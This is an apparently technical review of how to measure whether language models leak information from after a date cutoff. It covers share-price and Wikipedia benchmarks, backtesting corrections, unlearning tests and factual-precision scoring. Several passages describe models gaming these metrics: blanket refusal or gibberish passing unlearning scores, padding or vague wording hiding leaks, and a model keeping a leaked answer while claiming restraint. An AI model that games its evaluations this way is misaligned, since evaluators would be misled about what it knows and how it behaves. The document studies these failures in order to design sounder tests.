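A product doesn't necessarily give abstention any value, though. Huang and colleagues multiply the accuracy of the answers given by the answer rate and call the result effective accuracy. The number of answers cancels out:

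(correct / answered) × (answered / all questions) = correct / all questions.

Ordinary accuracy scores an abstention the same as an error. This stops a model from looking good by refusing, but it also rewards guessing.

### Who decides what an error costs?

One objection to a single score is that its weights are judgements about harm, and people disagree about harm. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the load limit of a lift. They consider it impractical to determine how much harm an error would do for every question and user, and prefer to state a penalty openly, even a somewhat arbitrary one, so that a good model can adjust to it.

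Leaving out the weights doesn't avoid the judgement either. Accuracy treats errors as no worse than abstentions, and a leakage rate treats useful answers as worthless. Ravikumar also shows that any three rewards produce the same ranking as some single threshold, as long as a correct answer earns more than an abstention and an abstention earns at least as much as an error. A graph of scores at every threshold therefore covers all such rewards. Including leakage adds a second weight, which turns the graph into a grid.

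A single number also doesn't show which part failed. If restraint and usefulness both run from 0 to 1, a model that scores 0.9 for restraint and 0.5 for usefulness has the same product (0.45) and the same average as a model with those scores reversed. Zhang and Stadie rejected a weighted sum for TEMPO because a good prediction could make up for a leak. A product has the same problem unless one of the factors is zero.

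Publishing the share of each kind of reply solves most of this, because readers can then apply their own weights. Suppose one assistant gives 80 good answers, leaks 5 times and refuses 15 requests, while another gives 60 good answers, never leaks and refuses 40. If a good answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a leak −k, the first assistant scores 80 − 5k and the second 60. The second scores higher when k is greater than 4, which means the reader thinks one leak does more harm than four good answers do good.

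## Which reference answer quality can be measured against

The scorer needs a reference answer whether quality is used as a threshold or as a weight. For a question about a past event, the obvious choice is the actual outcome, but a model can match that by leaking. Suppose a share costs $100 at the cutoff and analysts expect it to cost $115 a year later, but the price falls to $60.

| Prediction | How the model got it | Miss against the real price | Miss against the analysts |
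|---|---|---|---|
| $112 | Reasoned from permitted facts | $52 | $3 |
| $60 | Recalled the later price | $0 | $55 |

Measured against the real price, the leaked $60 prediction looks perfect and the honest $112 forecast looks poor. A test that requires an answer to be both leak-free and accurate enough would reject the $60 prediction for leakage and might reject the $112 one for quality, leaving no valid answer. Researchers have tried several other references, and each supports a different conclusion.

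| Reference | What a good score supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcome | The prediction came true | A leak scores best |
| Experts' forecast from the time | The answer resembles informed opinion at the cutoff | The experts may have been wrong |
| Page archived at the cutoff | The claims were on record by then | The page omits much that people knew |
| Citations in the same year | Other researchers soon noticed the paper | One citation doesn't make a paper notable |
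| Real outcome, corrected for leakage | The model forecasts well on average | The correction doesn't identify the leaked answers |
| Model that never saw the forbidden data | The tested model behaves as if it hadn't either | Such a model is often impractical to train |

### Share prices and analysts' forecasts

In the share-price task in *ExAnte*, Liu and colleagues measure the quality of a prediction by its distance from analysts' forecasts on the financial site MarketBeat, because a prediction within 3% of the real closing price counts as a leak. The task covers Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla on 251 trading days from September 2022 to September 2023. This makes 1,757 questions, each with a cutoff one year before the date of the price.

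The results below are the same in Liu and colleagues' 2025 preprint and the EACL version. Each cell gives the leakage rate, followed by the average error relative to the analysts. All three models date from August to October 2024, so the figures don't describe current systems.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.56%, $72.19 | 86.61%, $65.93 | 36.21%, $77.63 |
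| Instruction not to use later information | 7.15%, $490.69 | 43.89%, $84.11 | 5.91%, $85.26 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 5.37%, $471.23 | 79.65%, $73.95 | 7.74%, $180.69 |
| Worked example | 69.73%, $77.98 | 70.49%, $67.20 | 11.47%, $54.56 |
| Self-check and revision | 5.42%, $176.42 | 25.96%, $182.96 | 6.55%, $68.16 |

Gemini with a self-check has one of the best combinations of low leakage and accuracy, with 6.55% leakage and an average miss of $68.16. But self-checks can fail when a model refuses to revise a leaked answer. In one example, a model had predicted $256.06 for Microsoft, against a real price of $258.09. When the prompt asked it to revise the number if necessary, it replied that it couldn't predict future prices without later information and would therefore keep its earlier answer. When a fresh copy of the model did the checking, Gemini repeated its answer or refused in about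 40% of cases.

### Why a large error may come from restraint

If a few absurd predictions caused GPT-4o's average miss of $490.69, they must have been extreme. If 95% of the predictions still missed by $72.19 on average, the other 5% would need to miss by about $8,440 on average. Liu and colleagues report no medians and don't explain the increase.

Share splits are a likely cause. Amazon and Alphabet each split one share into twenty in mid-2022, and Tesla split one into three that August. Most of the task's cutoffs are before these splits, and all the prices to predict are from after them. An Alphabet share cost about $2,900 at the end of 2021, so an honest forecaster would have expected a price in the thousands a year later. After the split, the actual price was under $100.

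The analysts' forecasts in the benchmark are probably on the post-split scale. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o mostly gave numbers close to the real later prices, and these differed from the analysts' figures by only $72 on average, which would be impossible if the analysts' figures for Alphabet and Amazon were in the thousands. If the analysts' figures are post-split, an honest forecast of $3,000 for Alphabet would miss by well over $2,000. About 270 misses of $2,800, with all other predictions still $72 away, would produce GPT-4o's average. The step-by-step results also fit this explanation, because that prompt instructs the model to start from the true price at the cutoff, and GPT-4o's average miss with it was $471.23.

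If splits are the cause, much of GPT-4o's error came from keeping to the cutoff. Later knowledge could also reduce a model's error. With a cutoff in December 2021, a forecast of $150 for Alphabet would look sensible beside the analysts' figures, but Alphabet didn't announce its split until February 2022. The 3% rule would miss this leak unless the forecast happened to be near the real price. Later knowledge may therefore partly explain Gemini's low leakage and small error, although its training data may also have listed old prices adjusted for the split.

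Errors for each company would test the explanation. If it is right, the largest should come from Alphabet and Amazon. For individual companies, Liu and colleagues publish only leakage rates, and none for Nvidia. Another stock split may be why Nvidia's rate is missing. Nvidia turned one share into ten in June 2024, and Yahoo Finance, the source of the real prices, restates old prices after a split. A model that had memorized the original price would then fail the memorization check. Scorers could avoid these problems by converting every price to the scale in use at the cutoff and reporting the median error as a percentage.

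### What the 3% rule and the analysts add

Where leakage rates are lowest, most of the counted leaks may be honest forecasts that came close by chance. If honest forecasts fell evenly between 40% below and 40% above the real price, 6/80 = 7.5% of them would count as leaks. With the instruction, the rates were lower than that, at 7.15% for GPT-4o and 5.91% for Gemini. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the high rates with a plain prompt, because 43% of GPT-4o's predictions came within 0.1% of a price one year ahead.

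With the plain prompt, GPT-4o's rates for single companies range from 59% to 84%, all below its overall rate of 86.56%. The company rates probably use a stricter 1% margin, because they average about 66%, which is the overall rate that Liu and colleagues give for that margin.

The analysts were often wrong as well. With a plain prompt, Claude's predictions were mostly close to the real prices but differed from the analysts' forecasts by $65.93 on average, so the analysts must have missed the real prices by roughly that much. Gemini's self-checked predictions were about as far from the analysts' forecasts, at $68.16, so this difference hardly separates recalled prices from honest forecasts. Even with every price on one scale, a small difference shows only that a prediction wasn't absurd by the standards of the time.

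### How the Wikipedia reference works

For tasks that ask for facts about a topic, Liu and colleagues compare claims with an old version of the topic's Wikipedia page. They started from heavily viewed pages and had GPT-4o choose topics on which knowledge changed markedly at some point after 2010, which became the cutoff. In the instructions, they gave GPT-4o deep learning as an example of a suitable topic, with a cutoff in 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet transformed the field, and ancient Rome as an example of an unsuitable one.

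They then retrieved the version of the page closest to the cutoff and the latest version. A language model compares each claim with both.

| In the archived page | In the latest page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Supported |
| No | Yes | Leak |
| No | No | Unsupported, but not a leak |

No claim can be both supported and leaked, so the supported share Q and the leaked share L can't add up to more than 1. An answer with three supported claims, one leaked claim and one invented claim has Q = 0.6 and L = 0.2. Leaking therefore lowers an answer's quality. If the reference were the real outcome, leaking would raise it.

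This is the closest of *ExAnte*'s references to an ideal answer because it consists of things people had written down by about the cutoff, but a page doesn't contain everything people knew. If an editor added a novelist's birthplace in 2018, a model with a 2010 cutoff would appear to leak by mentioning it. A true fact that never reached the page also counts against quality, and a fact from after the cutoff isn't counted as leakage if editors have since deleted it. Liu and colleagues write that two versions work about as well as the full revision history, but they give no figures.

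Judgements can be wrong even when the page is good. Liu and colleagues present a claim about Facebook's acquisition of Instagram as valid for a cutoff at the end of 2011, although they note that the acquisition had not yet happened. A claim can also be supported without being worth making, which matters for short and vague answers.

### Citations as a sign of quality

The reference for computer science papers is much weaker. Each of the task's 98 questions names a research field and asks for notable papers that appeared in a given year, up to a specified date in that year. Liu and colleagues count a paper as high quality if it received at least one citation in the same calendar year.

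For a cutoff of 1 June 2014, citations from July to December 2014 also count, so the reference contains information from after the cutoff. It also favours papers from January over papers from May, which had less time to be cited. And one citation shows that somebody noticed a paper, but not that an expert would have listed it.

The scores barely change with leakage either. Between 15% and 23% of the papers met the standard, whatever the model and prompt. A self-check cut Gemini's leakage rate from 78.41% to 38.54%, but the share of high-quality papers only fell from 17.54% to 17.15%. The plain-prompt results also don't support Liu and colleagues' claim that accuracy rises with leakage, since quality was lowest for GPT-4o, which leaked most, and highest for Claude, which leaked least.

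A better reference would be a list that researchers made before the cutoff, such as the papers in a survey article or the winners of conference awards. A scorer could at least ignore citations made after the cutoff.

### Why scores alone can't reveal leakage

Many users want to know whether a model's forecasts come true, which can't be checked against a reference from before the cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) keep the real outcome as the reference and try to estimate how much leakage improved the score. The relevant date for this estimate is the training cutoff, when a model's training data end, because the model can't have memorized anything later.

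Testers score forecasts with the Brier loss, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A common check for leakage compares the loss on events before and after the model's training cutoff. If the loss is much lower on the earlier events, testers suspect that the training data revealed their outcomes.

To test the check, Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models only questions that resolved at least 30 days after their training cutoffs, so no model could have memorized an outcome. Four of the five still beat the crowd's forecasts by significantly more on the older questions, with gaps of up to 0.061. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency, meaning that a model legitimately knows more about the period near the end of its training data.

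Let m₀ be the honest loss, which the model would have without leakage, and L the amount by which leakage reduces it. The tester observes only the difference:

m = m₀ − L.

If the average observed loss on events before the training cutoff is 0.10, the honest loss could be 0.10 with no leakage, 0.25 with leakage reducing it by 0.15, or any other value up to 1. The inflation, which is the average of L, could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.90. Adding questions would make the 0.10 estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow that range. Equal losses before and after the training cutoff also don't prove that a test is free of leakage.

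A little leakage can matter a great deal. Zhang and Stadie assume that a leak moves a forecast some fraction w of the way from its honest value to the outcome. The remaining loss is then (1 − w)² times the honest loss, so leakage removes a share of

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

Suppose the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens. A partial memory that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, or 70%, cuts the loss by 75%, from 0.36 to 0.09.

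### Two ways to estimate the inflation

One estimate uses a known training cutoff. Honest ability should change gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in the loss at that date suggests leakage. The jump measures leakage only for events close to the cutoff. Extending it to the whole test requires an assumption about honest performance on earlier events, and that assumption failed on Zhang and Stadie's programming data.

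The other estimate uses a control model whose training data contain none of the outcomes. If both models' performance without leakage would change in the same way over time, any additional change in the tested model's performance is due to leakage. The losses in this table are invented.

| Model | Loss before the tested model's training cutoff | Loss after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
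| Clean control | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The estimated inflation is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, so the leakage-adjusted loss is

0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16.

The control must respond to the age of questions in the same way as the tested model, but it doesn't need to forecast as well. Zhang and Stadie found no significant inflation for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B when they used GPT-5, which they had matched in advance, as the control. When they substituted the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimate rose to 0.055, which would look like leakage. This comparison requires more of a control than TEMPO's floor does, since that floor came from different questions.

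### A test with planted leakage

Zhang and Stadie checked their methods on leakage they had planted. They trained two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens of text, including news-style documents about forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes and the other's left them out. For questions without such documents, the two copies' losses were about equal. One document per question gave the copy that saw the outcomes an advantage of about 0.01, and 64 documents gave it 0.063.

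The jump at the artificial training cutoff was 0.052, but the average inflation on the affected questions was 0.024. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "No", the first copy also learned to lean towards "No", which hurt its forecasts of later events and made the jump larger. Subtracting the whole jump from this model's performance would correct for about twice as much leakage as there was.

The results on current models are mostly negative. In comparisons with other companies' models, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no significant jump at their own training cutoffs. But a comparison of GPT-5.5 with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made before the outcomes found a jump of 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), though only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff. The negative results don't rule out small leaks, because the smallest effect that the comparisons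 across companies could reliably detect was between 0.05 and 0.11, depending on the model.

An adjusted score exposes one form of evasion. A model that answers 50% to every question has a loss of 0.25 and no inflation to remove, so it looks poor whenever informed forecasters do better. An outright refusal contains no probability, so the scorer still has to decide how to score it. The correction also applies to an average, so it can't be used to identify which answers are clean, as a joint validity test requires.

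### Unlearning and the model that never saw the data

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget part of its training data, such as documents about a private person. After unlearning, no single answer to a question about that person is correct. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made this point early and proposed comparing the unlearned model with one never trained on that data.

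They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. A model learns all of them and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. The reference is a model that learned only the others. For each question about a forgotten author, the scorer computes a truth ratio:

**truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer.**

The probabilities are adjusted for answer length. If a model gives the wrong answers an average probability of 0.02 and the correct answer 0.10, the ratio is 0.2, so the model still favours the correct answer. A model with no information about the author might give both 0.05, for a ratio of 1.

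The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ratios from the two models. Its p-value is the forget quality, and a high value means the test found no clear difference. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, and *TULIP* (2026) still uses the measure.

The test is easier to pass when there is less to forget. With two authors and 40 questions, the two sets of ratios can differ by about 0.30 on the test's scale from 0 to 1 before the p-value falls below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, they can differ by only about 0.10. A high forget quality on the smallest task is therefore weak evidence that the models behave alike.

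Maini and colleagues can train their reference model with little compute because it only has to learn a few thousand invented facts. Testing a date cutoff this way is much harder. Zhang and Stadie point out that a clean reference model's training data would have to predate every question in the test, which would leave it too outdated to stand in for the model under examination.

### Whether refusal or gibberish can pass

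The truth ratio doesn't depend on what the model writes. A model that replies "I don't know" but still assigns the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones should fail, because its ratios will be lower than the reference model's. A model that writes gibberish doesn't automatically pass either, because the test detects differences from the reference model in both directions.

Scores based only on the reply are much easier to satisfy. Many studies treat a low ROUGE score, which means the reply reproduces little of the original answer's wording, as success. According to Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, blanket refusal can push this overlap towards zero, while a reference model that never saw the data would still get some answers partly right. They point out that several later studies use TOFU's questions without its reference model, so refusal can count as forgetting. They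 also criticize other benchmarks for treating low overlap or low accuracy as success without comparing it with a reference model's results.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that produced little but the word "always" after training pushed it away from the forbidden text. Its scores fell almost to zero, so unlearning appeared successful. In another case, overlap fell from 1.00 to 0.20 although the reply still contained a private detail in different words. The paper proposes using a language model as judge instead, but one of its criteria is that a reply should differ notably from the original, and a refusal easily meets it.

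Maini and colleagues also measure utility, or how well the model still answers other questions, which detects a model that has collapsed altogether. The choice of average affects how much this measure detects. Suppose a model scores 0.05 on the invented authors it should remember, because it now refuses to discuss them, and 0.90 on both real authors and world facts. The plain average is 0.62, while the harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any part is low, is 0.14. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes TOFU's utility as a harmonic mean, whereas *TULIP* uses a plain average.

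Matching outputs still don't prove that the information is gone. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that models can appear to have forgotten while their internal representations differ from those of a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which a little further training, or storing the model's numbers less precisely, brought back supposedly forgotten information.

The retrained model is a good reference for judging whether training data still influence a model, but a poor one for judging whether an answer helps the user. If someone asks the retrained model about an author it has never seen, it may well invent a plausible biography. A model that says "I don't know" could fail the comparison because it behaves differently, although most users would prefer that answer to an invented one.

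## Whether short, vague or padded answers can pass the quality check

A quality check needs a way to compare answers with the reference answer. On the Wikipedia task, Liu et al. and Ding et al. both use factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported by the page archived at the cutoff. A model can't pass this check by inventing facts, but it can score 100% with a single well-known claim.

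### What factual precision counts

The table applies the comparison with the archived and latest pages to invented claims about Twitter as of 1 May 2015.

| In the archived page | In the latest page | Example | Leak? | Raises precision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | "Dick Costolo runs Twitter." | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | "Twitter launched in 2006." | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | "Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022." | Yes | No |
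| No | No | "Twitter belongs to Google." | No | No |

The claim about Google doesn't leak, but it lowers precision as much as the claim about Musk does. Precision can therefore distinguish a good answer from a wrong guess, unlike a leakage rate. The sentence "Twitter is a topic on which there is a great deal to say" should also lower precision, because neither page supports it.

The archived page supports the claim "Twitter is a website", so an answer that consists only of this claim has no leakage and perfect precision, and is valid at any threshold. Detecting what the answer leaves out would require measuring factual recall, the share of the facts needed in a good answer that it includes. Neither team measures recall on this task.

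Liu and colleagues tell the model that judges each claim to consider relevance, depth and level of detail. But the model answers only yes or no on whether the claim is consistent with the page, and its instructions don't include rejecting a claim for being obvious.

Vague wording can also turn a leak into a supported claim. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model had to write about the novel series *A Song of Ice and Fire* with a cutoff at the end of 2010. It wrote that the series inspired HBO's *Game of Thrones*, which aired from 2011 to 2019. This is a leak, because the archived page mentions only a planned debut in 2011. "HBO is adapting the series for television" would probably pass, and should, because this was public knowledge in 2010. "The series is popular" would probably pass too, although it tells the reader almost nothing.

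### What asking for five facts controls

Liu and colleagues prompt the model for five short, distinct facts. An answer that follows the prompt can't consist of one safe claim or hide a leak among fifty harmless ones, but the prompt doesn't specify which five facts to give.

Ding and colleagues show what their training did to an answer about the actress Emma Watson with a cutoff of 1 January 2011. Before training, two of the model's five facts were leaks: her appointment as a UN Women Goodwill Ambassador and her graduation from Brown University, both in 2014. After training, it gave these facts:

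1. She was born on 15 April 1990.
2. She was known for playing Hermione Granger in the Harry Potter films.
3. She was 20 years old on 1 January 2011.
4. She had appeared in *Harry Potter and the Deathly Hallows – Part 1*.
5. She was a British actress.

Nothing here leaks, and the fourth fact is fairly specific, since the film had come out only two months earlier. But the third fact follows from the first, and anyone who asked would probably already know the fifth. The list could score 100% on precision with perhaps three facts' worth of information. We can't tell from one published example how often this happens.

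The training did little to encourage more useful lists. GPT-5.4, which wrote the critiques, had instructions to mark a list as right if every claim was plausible and valid at the cutoff, so five obvious facts would meet the standard as well as five useful ones.

### Why short answers and padded answers both gain

Where the number of claims is free, the best length depends on how the scorer counts leaks. Suppose each claim has a 14% chance of leaking, independently of the others. If any leak fails the whole answer, an answer with n claims passes with probability 0.86ⁿ:

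- one claim: 86%
- five claims: 0.86⁵ ≈ 47%
- ten claims: 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 22%

Short answers still have an advantage when the quality check requires a minimum precision. Suppose that 66% of claims are supported, 14% leak and 20% appear in neither page, and that the minimum precision is 0.6. A one-claim answer is valid 66% of the time. A five-claim answer needs no leaks and at least three supported claims, which happens about 43% of the time. A model that picks an obvious fact for its single claim will do even better.

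If the scorer averages leaks over claims instead, padding helps. The answers in this table are invented.

| Answer | Claims | Any leak? | Share of claims that leak | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four useful facts and one leak | 5 | Yes | 20% | 80% |
| The same, plus five obvious facts | 10 | Yes | 10% | 90% |
| One obvious fact | 1 | No | 0% | 100% |
| Five useful facts | 5 | No | 0% | 100% |

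The padded answer reveals the same amount about the future as the first answer, but it scores better on both averages. The last two answers get the same scores, although only one of them would help a reader.

Shortening an answer improves its average only if the model keeps its safest claims. If every claim is equally likely to leak, the expected share of leaks is 14% at any length. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) reports a result on factual accuracy that fits this. A version of a model trained to prefer the shortest of its own answers made very few claims, and its precision was poor.

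### Weighting claims by their effect on a forecast

Zhang and colleagues' influence-weighted leakage rate weights each claim by how much it moves the forecast, which discourages padding. The weight is the claim's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each contributor adds to a joint result. It is the average change in the forecast when the claim is added, taken over every order in which the claims could be added. They test every subset of claims for rationales with up to eight claims, and a sample of at most 1,200 subsets for longer ones.

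Suppose a model forecasts 50% when it sees no claims, 60% with clean claim A, 80% with leaked claim B and 90% with both. A adds 10 points whenever it arrives and B adds 30, so the leaked share of the total influence is

30 / (10 + 30) = 75%.

Adding claim C, which never changes the forecast, lowers the plain share of leaked claims from one half to one third. The weighted rate stays at 75% because C has zero weight.

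Weighting claims by influence also matters in real rationales. When models predicted basketball salaries with only a cutoff in the prompt, the most influential claim was a leak in 70.8% of cases. Among the five most influential claims, an average of 48.2% were leaks. An unweighted average hides this difference because it counts every claim equally.

The method removes the reward for irrelevant padding, but two other kinds of padding can still lower the rate. The formula ignores the direction of each effect, so a model could add two clean claims, one that raises the forecast by 10 points and one that lowers it by 10. The forecast stays at 90%, but the leaked share falls to 30 / 60 = 50%.

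A model could also restate a leak in vague terms. Suppose the leak and its vague version each move the forecast from 50% to 80%, and the two together also move it to 80%. Each then gets half the credit. If the date checker accepts the vague version as clean, the leaked share falls from 100% to 50%.

Model judges do accept vague leaks. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model had to rank five healthcare shares as of 1 December 2019, before the Covid-19 pandemic. Its first rationale included Moderna's vaccine announcement of January 2020. After a model judge without web search checked the claims, the rationale no longer referred explicitly to the pandemic, but two leaks remained, including an undated mention of a vaccine as a "catalyst". Both looked like general remarks about the market. The new ranking was correct except for two neighbouring shares in the wrong order.

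Zhang and colleagues' own scoring, which can search the web for dates, still flagged both claims. But it judges 30% to 50% of claims by their type, without a search, and treats definitions and stable facts as safe. A leak vague enough to look timeless might therefore go undetected.

This weighting can't be applied to the Wikipedia task, because a description of Twitter or Emma Watson contains no forecast that a claim could change. Zhang and colleagues leave open-ended writing to future work.

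### How TimeSPEC filters claims

TimeSPEC applies similar checks to a draft forecast and has the model rewrite it if any claims leaked. The model keeps the claims that passed and searches again with different queries. The checker then examines the new draft and discards any remaining leaks, so the final prompt contains only the question and the claims that passed.

On the 1,942 questions whose outcomes the models could have learned, a date-limited web search without a checker produced weighted leakage of 4.7% to 13.1%, depending on the model. TimeSPEC reduced this to between 0.8% and 1.8%. The forecasting score, which runs from 0 to 100, fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

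The forecasting score helps detect vague evidence. If the checker left only generalities, the final forecast should score worse on questions that need specific knowledge. The score is less useful for this when the model remembers the outcome, because the model could then forecast well even from empty claims.

### Wikipedia results after training

The table shows Ding and colleagues' leakage rates on the Wikipedia task beside their precision figures. The last column, calculated for this report by subtracting the other two from 100%, estimates the share of claims that appear in neither page.

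| Model | Leaked | Supported (precision) | In neither page (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 21.82% | 61.67% | 16.51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after | 14.04% | 66.24% | 19.72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 23.34% | 69.49% | 7.17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B after | 11.76% | 73.81% | 14.43% |
| GPT-5.4, for comparison | 13.28% | 81.37% | 5.35% |

Precision rose, so neither model can have reduced its leakage just by refusing to answer or by replacing leaks with made-up information. Either would have lowered precision or left it unchanged.

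The last column is less encouraging. Leakage fell by 11.58 points for the larger model, but supported claims rose by only 4.32. Claims that neither page supports rose by the other 7.26 points, or 63% of the reduction in leakage. For the smaller model, they rose by 3.21 points, or 41% of the 7.78-point reduction. These are net changes, so we can't tell from them what replaced any particular leak.

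The calculation assumes that both rates are shares of the same claims. Ding and colleagues define them that way in their appendix, but elsewhere they say a question counts as leaked if any of its claims leaks. If the published leakage rates are shares of questions, the table overstates the share of leaked claims and understates the share of claims in neither page.

A claim that appears on neither page may be invented, true but missing from Wikipedia, or too vague for the judge to match. Asking for five facts may contribute to the increase, because a model that leaves out a leaked fact must replace it with another claim.

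Training on critiques about dates seems to matter too. When Ding and colleagues trained the smaller model on critiques that checked only whether claims were true, the calculated share was 16.21%, almost the same as before training. When they kept the critiques about dates but removed the final verdicts, the share was 21.47%.

The precision gains are under five points and have no error bars. The test set has about 527 prompts, but each topic appears in four wordings, so there are probably only about 130 separate topics. A supported claim may still be obvious, so the gains don't show that the answers became more informative.

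### Length penalties and F1@K

Researchers who study factual accuracy met the same problem before anyone applied precision to date cutoffs. *FActScore* (2023) made precision, the share of claims that are supported, a standard measure for long answers. It averages precision only over the prompts that a model answers, and it warns that a model could raise its score by abstaining often or stating fewer facts.

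Their software therefore also reports the share of prompts answered and applies a length penalty. For an answer with n claims, where n is less than 10, the penalty multiplies precision by exp(1 − 10/n).

*VERISCORE* (2024) uses F1@K, a score that Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced with their fact-checking system SAFE. For an answer with S supported claims out of n,

- precision P = S / n
- recall R = S / K, up to a maximum of 1
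- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0.

K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. *VERISCORE* sets K to the median number of claims across all the models' answers to that kind of question. The answers below are invented examples that assume K = 10.

| Answer | Precision | Precision with length penalty | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 obvious fact | 100% | 0.01% | 18% |
| 5 useful facts | 100% | 37% | 67% |
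| 8 useful facts and 2 inventions | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 obvious facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both remedies stop an answer with a single safe claim from ranking first, but they don't distinguish useful facts from obvious ones, so an answer that lists ten obvious facts ranks first on every measure. "Recall" here means only that an answer has enough supported claims, whatever they are about.

F1@K would also add nothing to the Wikipedia task. If every answer contains the five claims requested, n and K are both 5, so recall and F1@K both equal precision.

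### Training on factual precision alone

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with precision as the goal and measured its answers on six sets of questions. GPT-4o also compared each answer with the original model's answer to the same question. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer.

Their full reward for an answer with F supported claims out of T is

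**F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).**

The first term is precision, the second rewards detail and the third rewards relevance. The model was trained with different weights for detail (λ) and relevance (μ).

| Training reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
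| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone greatly improved precision and increased the number of supported facts in the answers. Yet GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding a reward for detail improved precision and the number of supported facts again, but lowered the trained model's win rate against the original further. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the model had added true but general statements that had little to do with the question.

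An early version of the model padded its answer to the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, that it had few details about his work, and that it could explain immigration law instead. It then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. A scorer who counted supported claims would have rated this answer highly.

Chen and colleagues also warn that a model trained on precision learns to write short answers, but the precision-only row doesn't show this. The reason may be that they divide by T + 1 to avoid dividing by zero, which also penalizes short answers. When every claim is correct, an answer with one claim scores 1/2, one with five scores 5/6 and one with fifty scores 50/51.

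An earlier stage of their training shows the effect of brevity more clearly. They had the original model write ten answers to each question, then trained it to imitate the one with the highest precision. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. In a later experiment, they trained the model to prefer one answer over another, pairing only answers of similar length so that it wouldn't learn to prefer short ones.

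The relevance reward did most to prevent padding. Chen and colleagues' abstract describes a reward with three parts, but their main model uses only precision and relevance. They consider the version that also gives a small weight to detail a reasonable alternative. The differences between the two are small, and the table gives no margin of error.

### What a judge of relevance can miss

A model judge can detect that an answer about immigration law doesn't identify Leon Wildes, but it is much less reliable at judging whether the answer is true. Chen and colleagues also compared QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, with Qwen2.5-32B, which answers directly. QwQ's precision was lower, at 38.3% against 51.4%, but GPT-4o chose its answers 68.0% of the time. On one set of difficult questions, QwQ won 75.7% of the comparisons with a precision of 13.9%.

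The judge therefore needs a separate fact check. Chen and colleagues used different judges in training and testing, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned to score well with one judge. But they didn't have people confirm the results, because checking long answers by hand is expensive.

A judge today who compares two descriptions of Twitter may well prefer the one that mentions Musk because it seems better informed, even if the mention leaks information from after the date cutoff. The relevance reward could therefore encourage leaks. To prevent this, a scorer should remove leaky answers before the comparison, then give the judge the cutoff and the archived page.

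Another option is to list in advance the facts that an answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training with a factual checklist for each question, a reward for readable answers and a penalty for long or repetitive ones. *FActScore*, by contrast, penalizes short answers. With a checklist, obvious facts would score well only if they were on the list, however many the answer gave, and padding would not raise the score.

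A checklist suits the Wikipedia task poorly because the task is to give any five facts, and a long page may contain hundreds of good ones. A more specific question would solve this. For example, with a cutoff of 1 May 2015, the answer to "Who runs Twitter, and how long can a message be?" consists of two permitted facts, and a vague answer such as "Twitter is a website" contains neither.

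## Telling selective restraint from blanket refusal

The event-date task has no permitted date to measure answer quality against, but a scorer can still detect blanket refusal by adding matched questions that have the same form and a permitted answer. For a date cutoff, the simplest way to write one is to ask about the same event with a cutoff after it.

For example, the Costa Concordia ran aground on 13 January 2012. When asked for the date, the model should reply "I don't know" if its cutoff is 6 January and give the date if its cutoff is 20 January. A model that ignores the cutoff will get one of the two wrong.

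Suppose a scorer asks three hypothetical models 100 questions of each kind, all about events that the models dated correctly in the memorization check.

| Model | Cutoff before the event: leaks | Cutoff before the event: abstains | Cutoff after the event: correct | Cutoff after the event: wrong | Cutoff after the event: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
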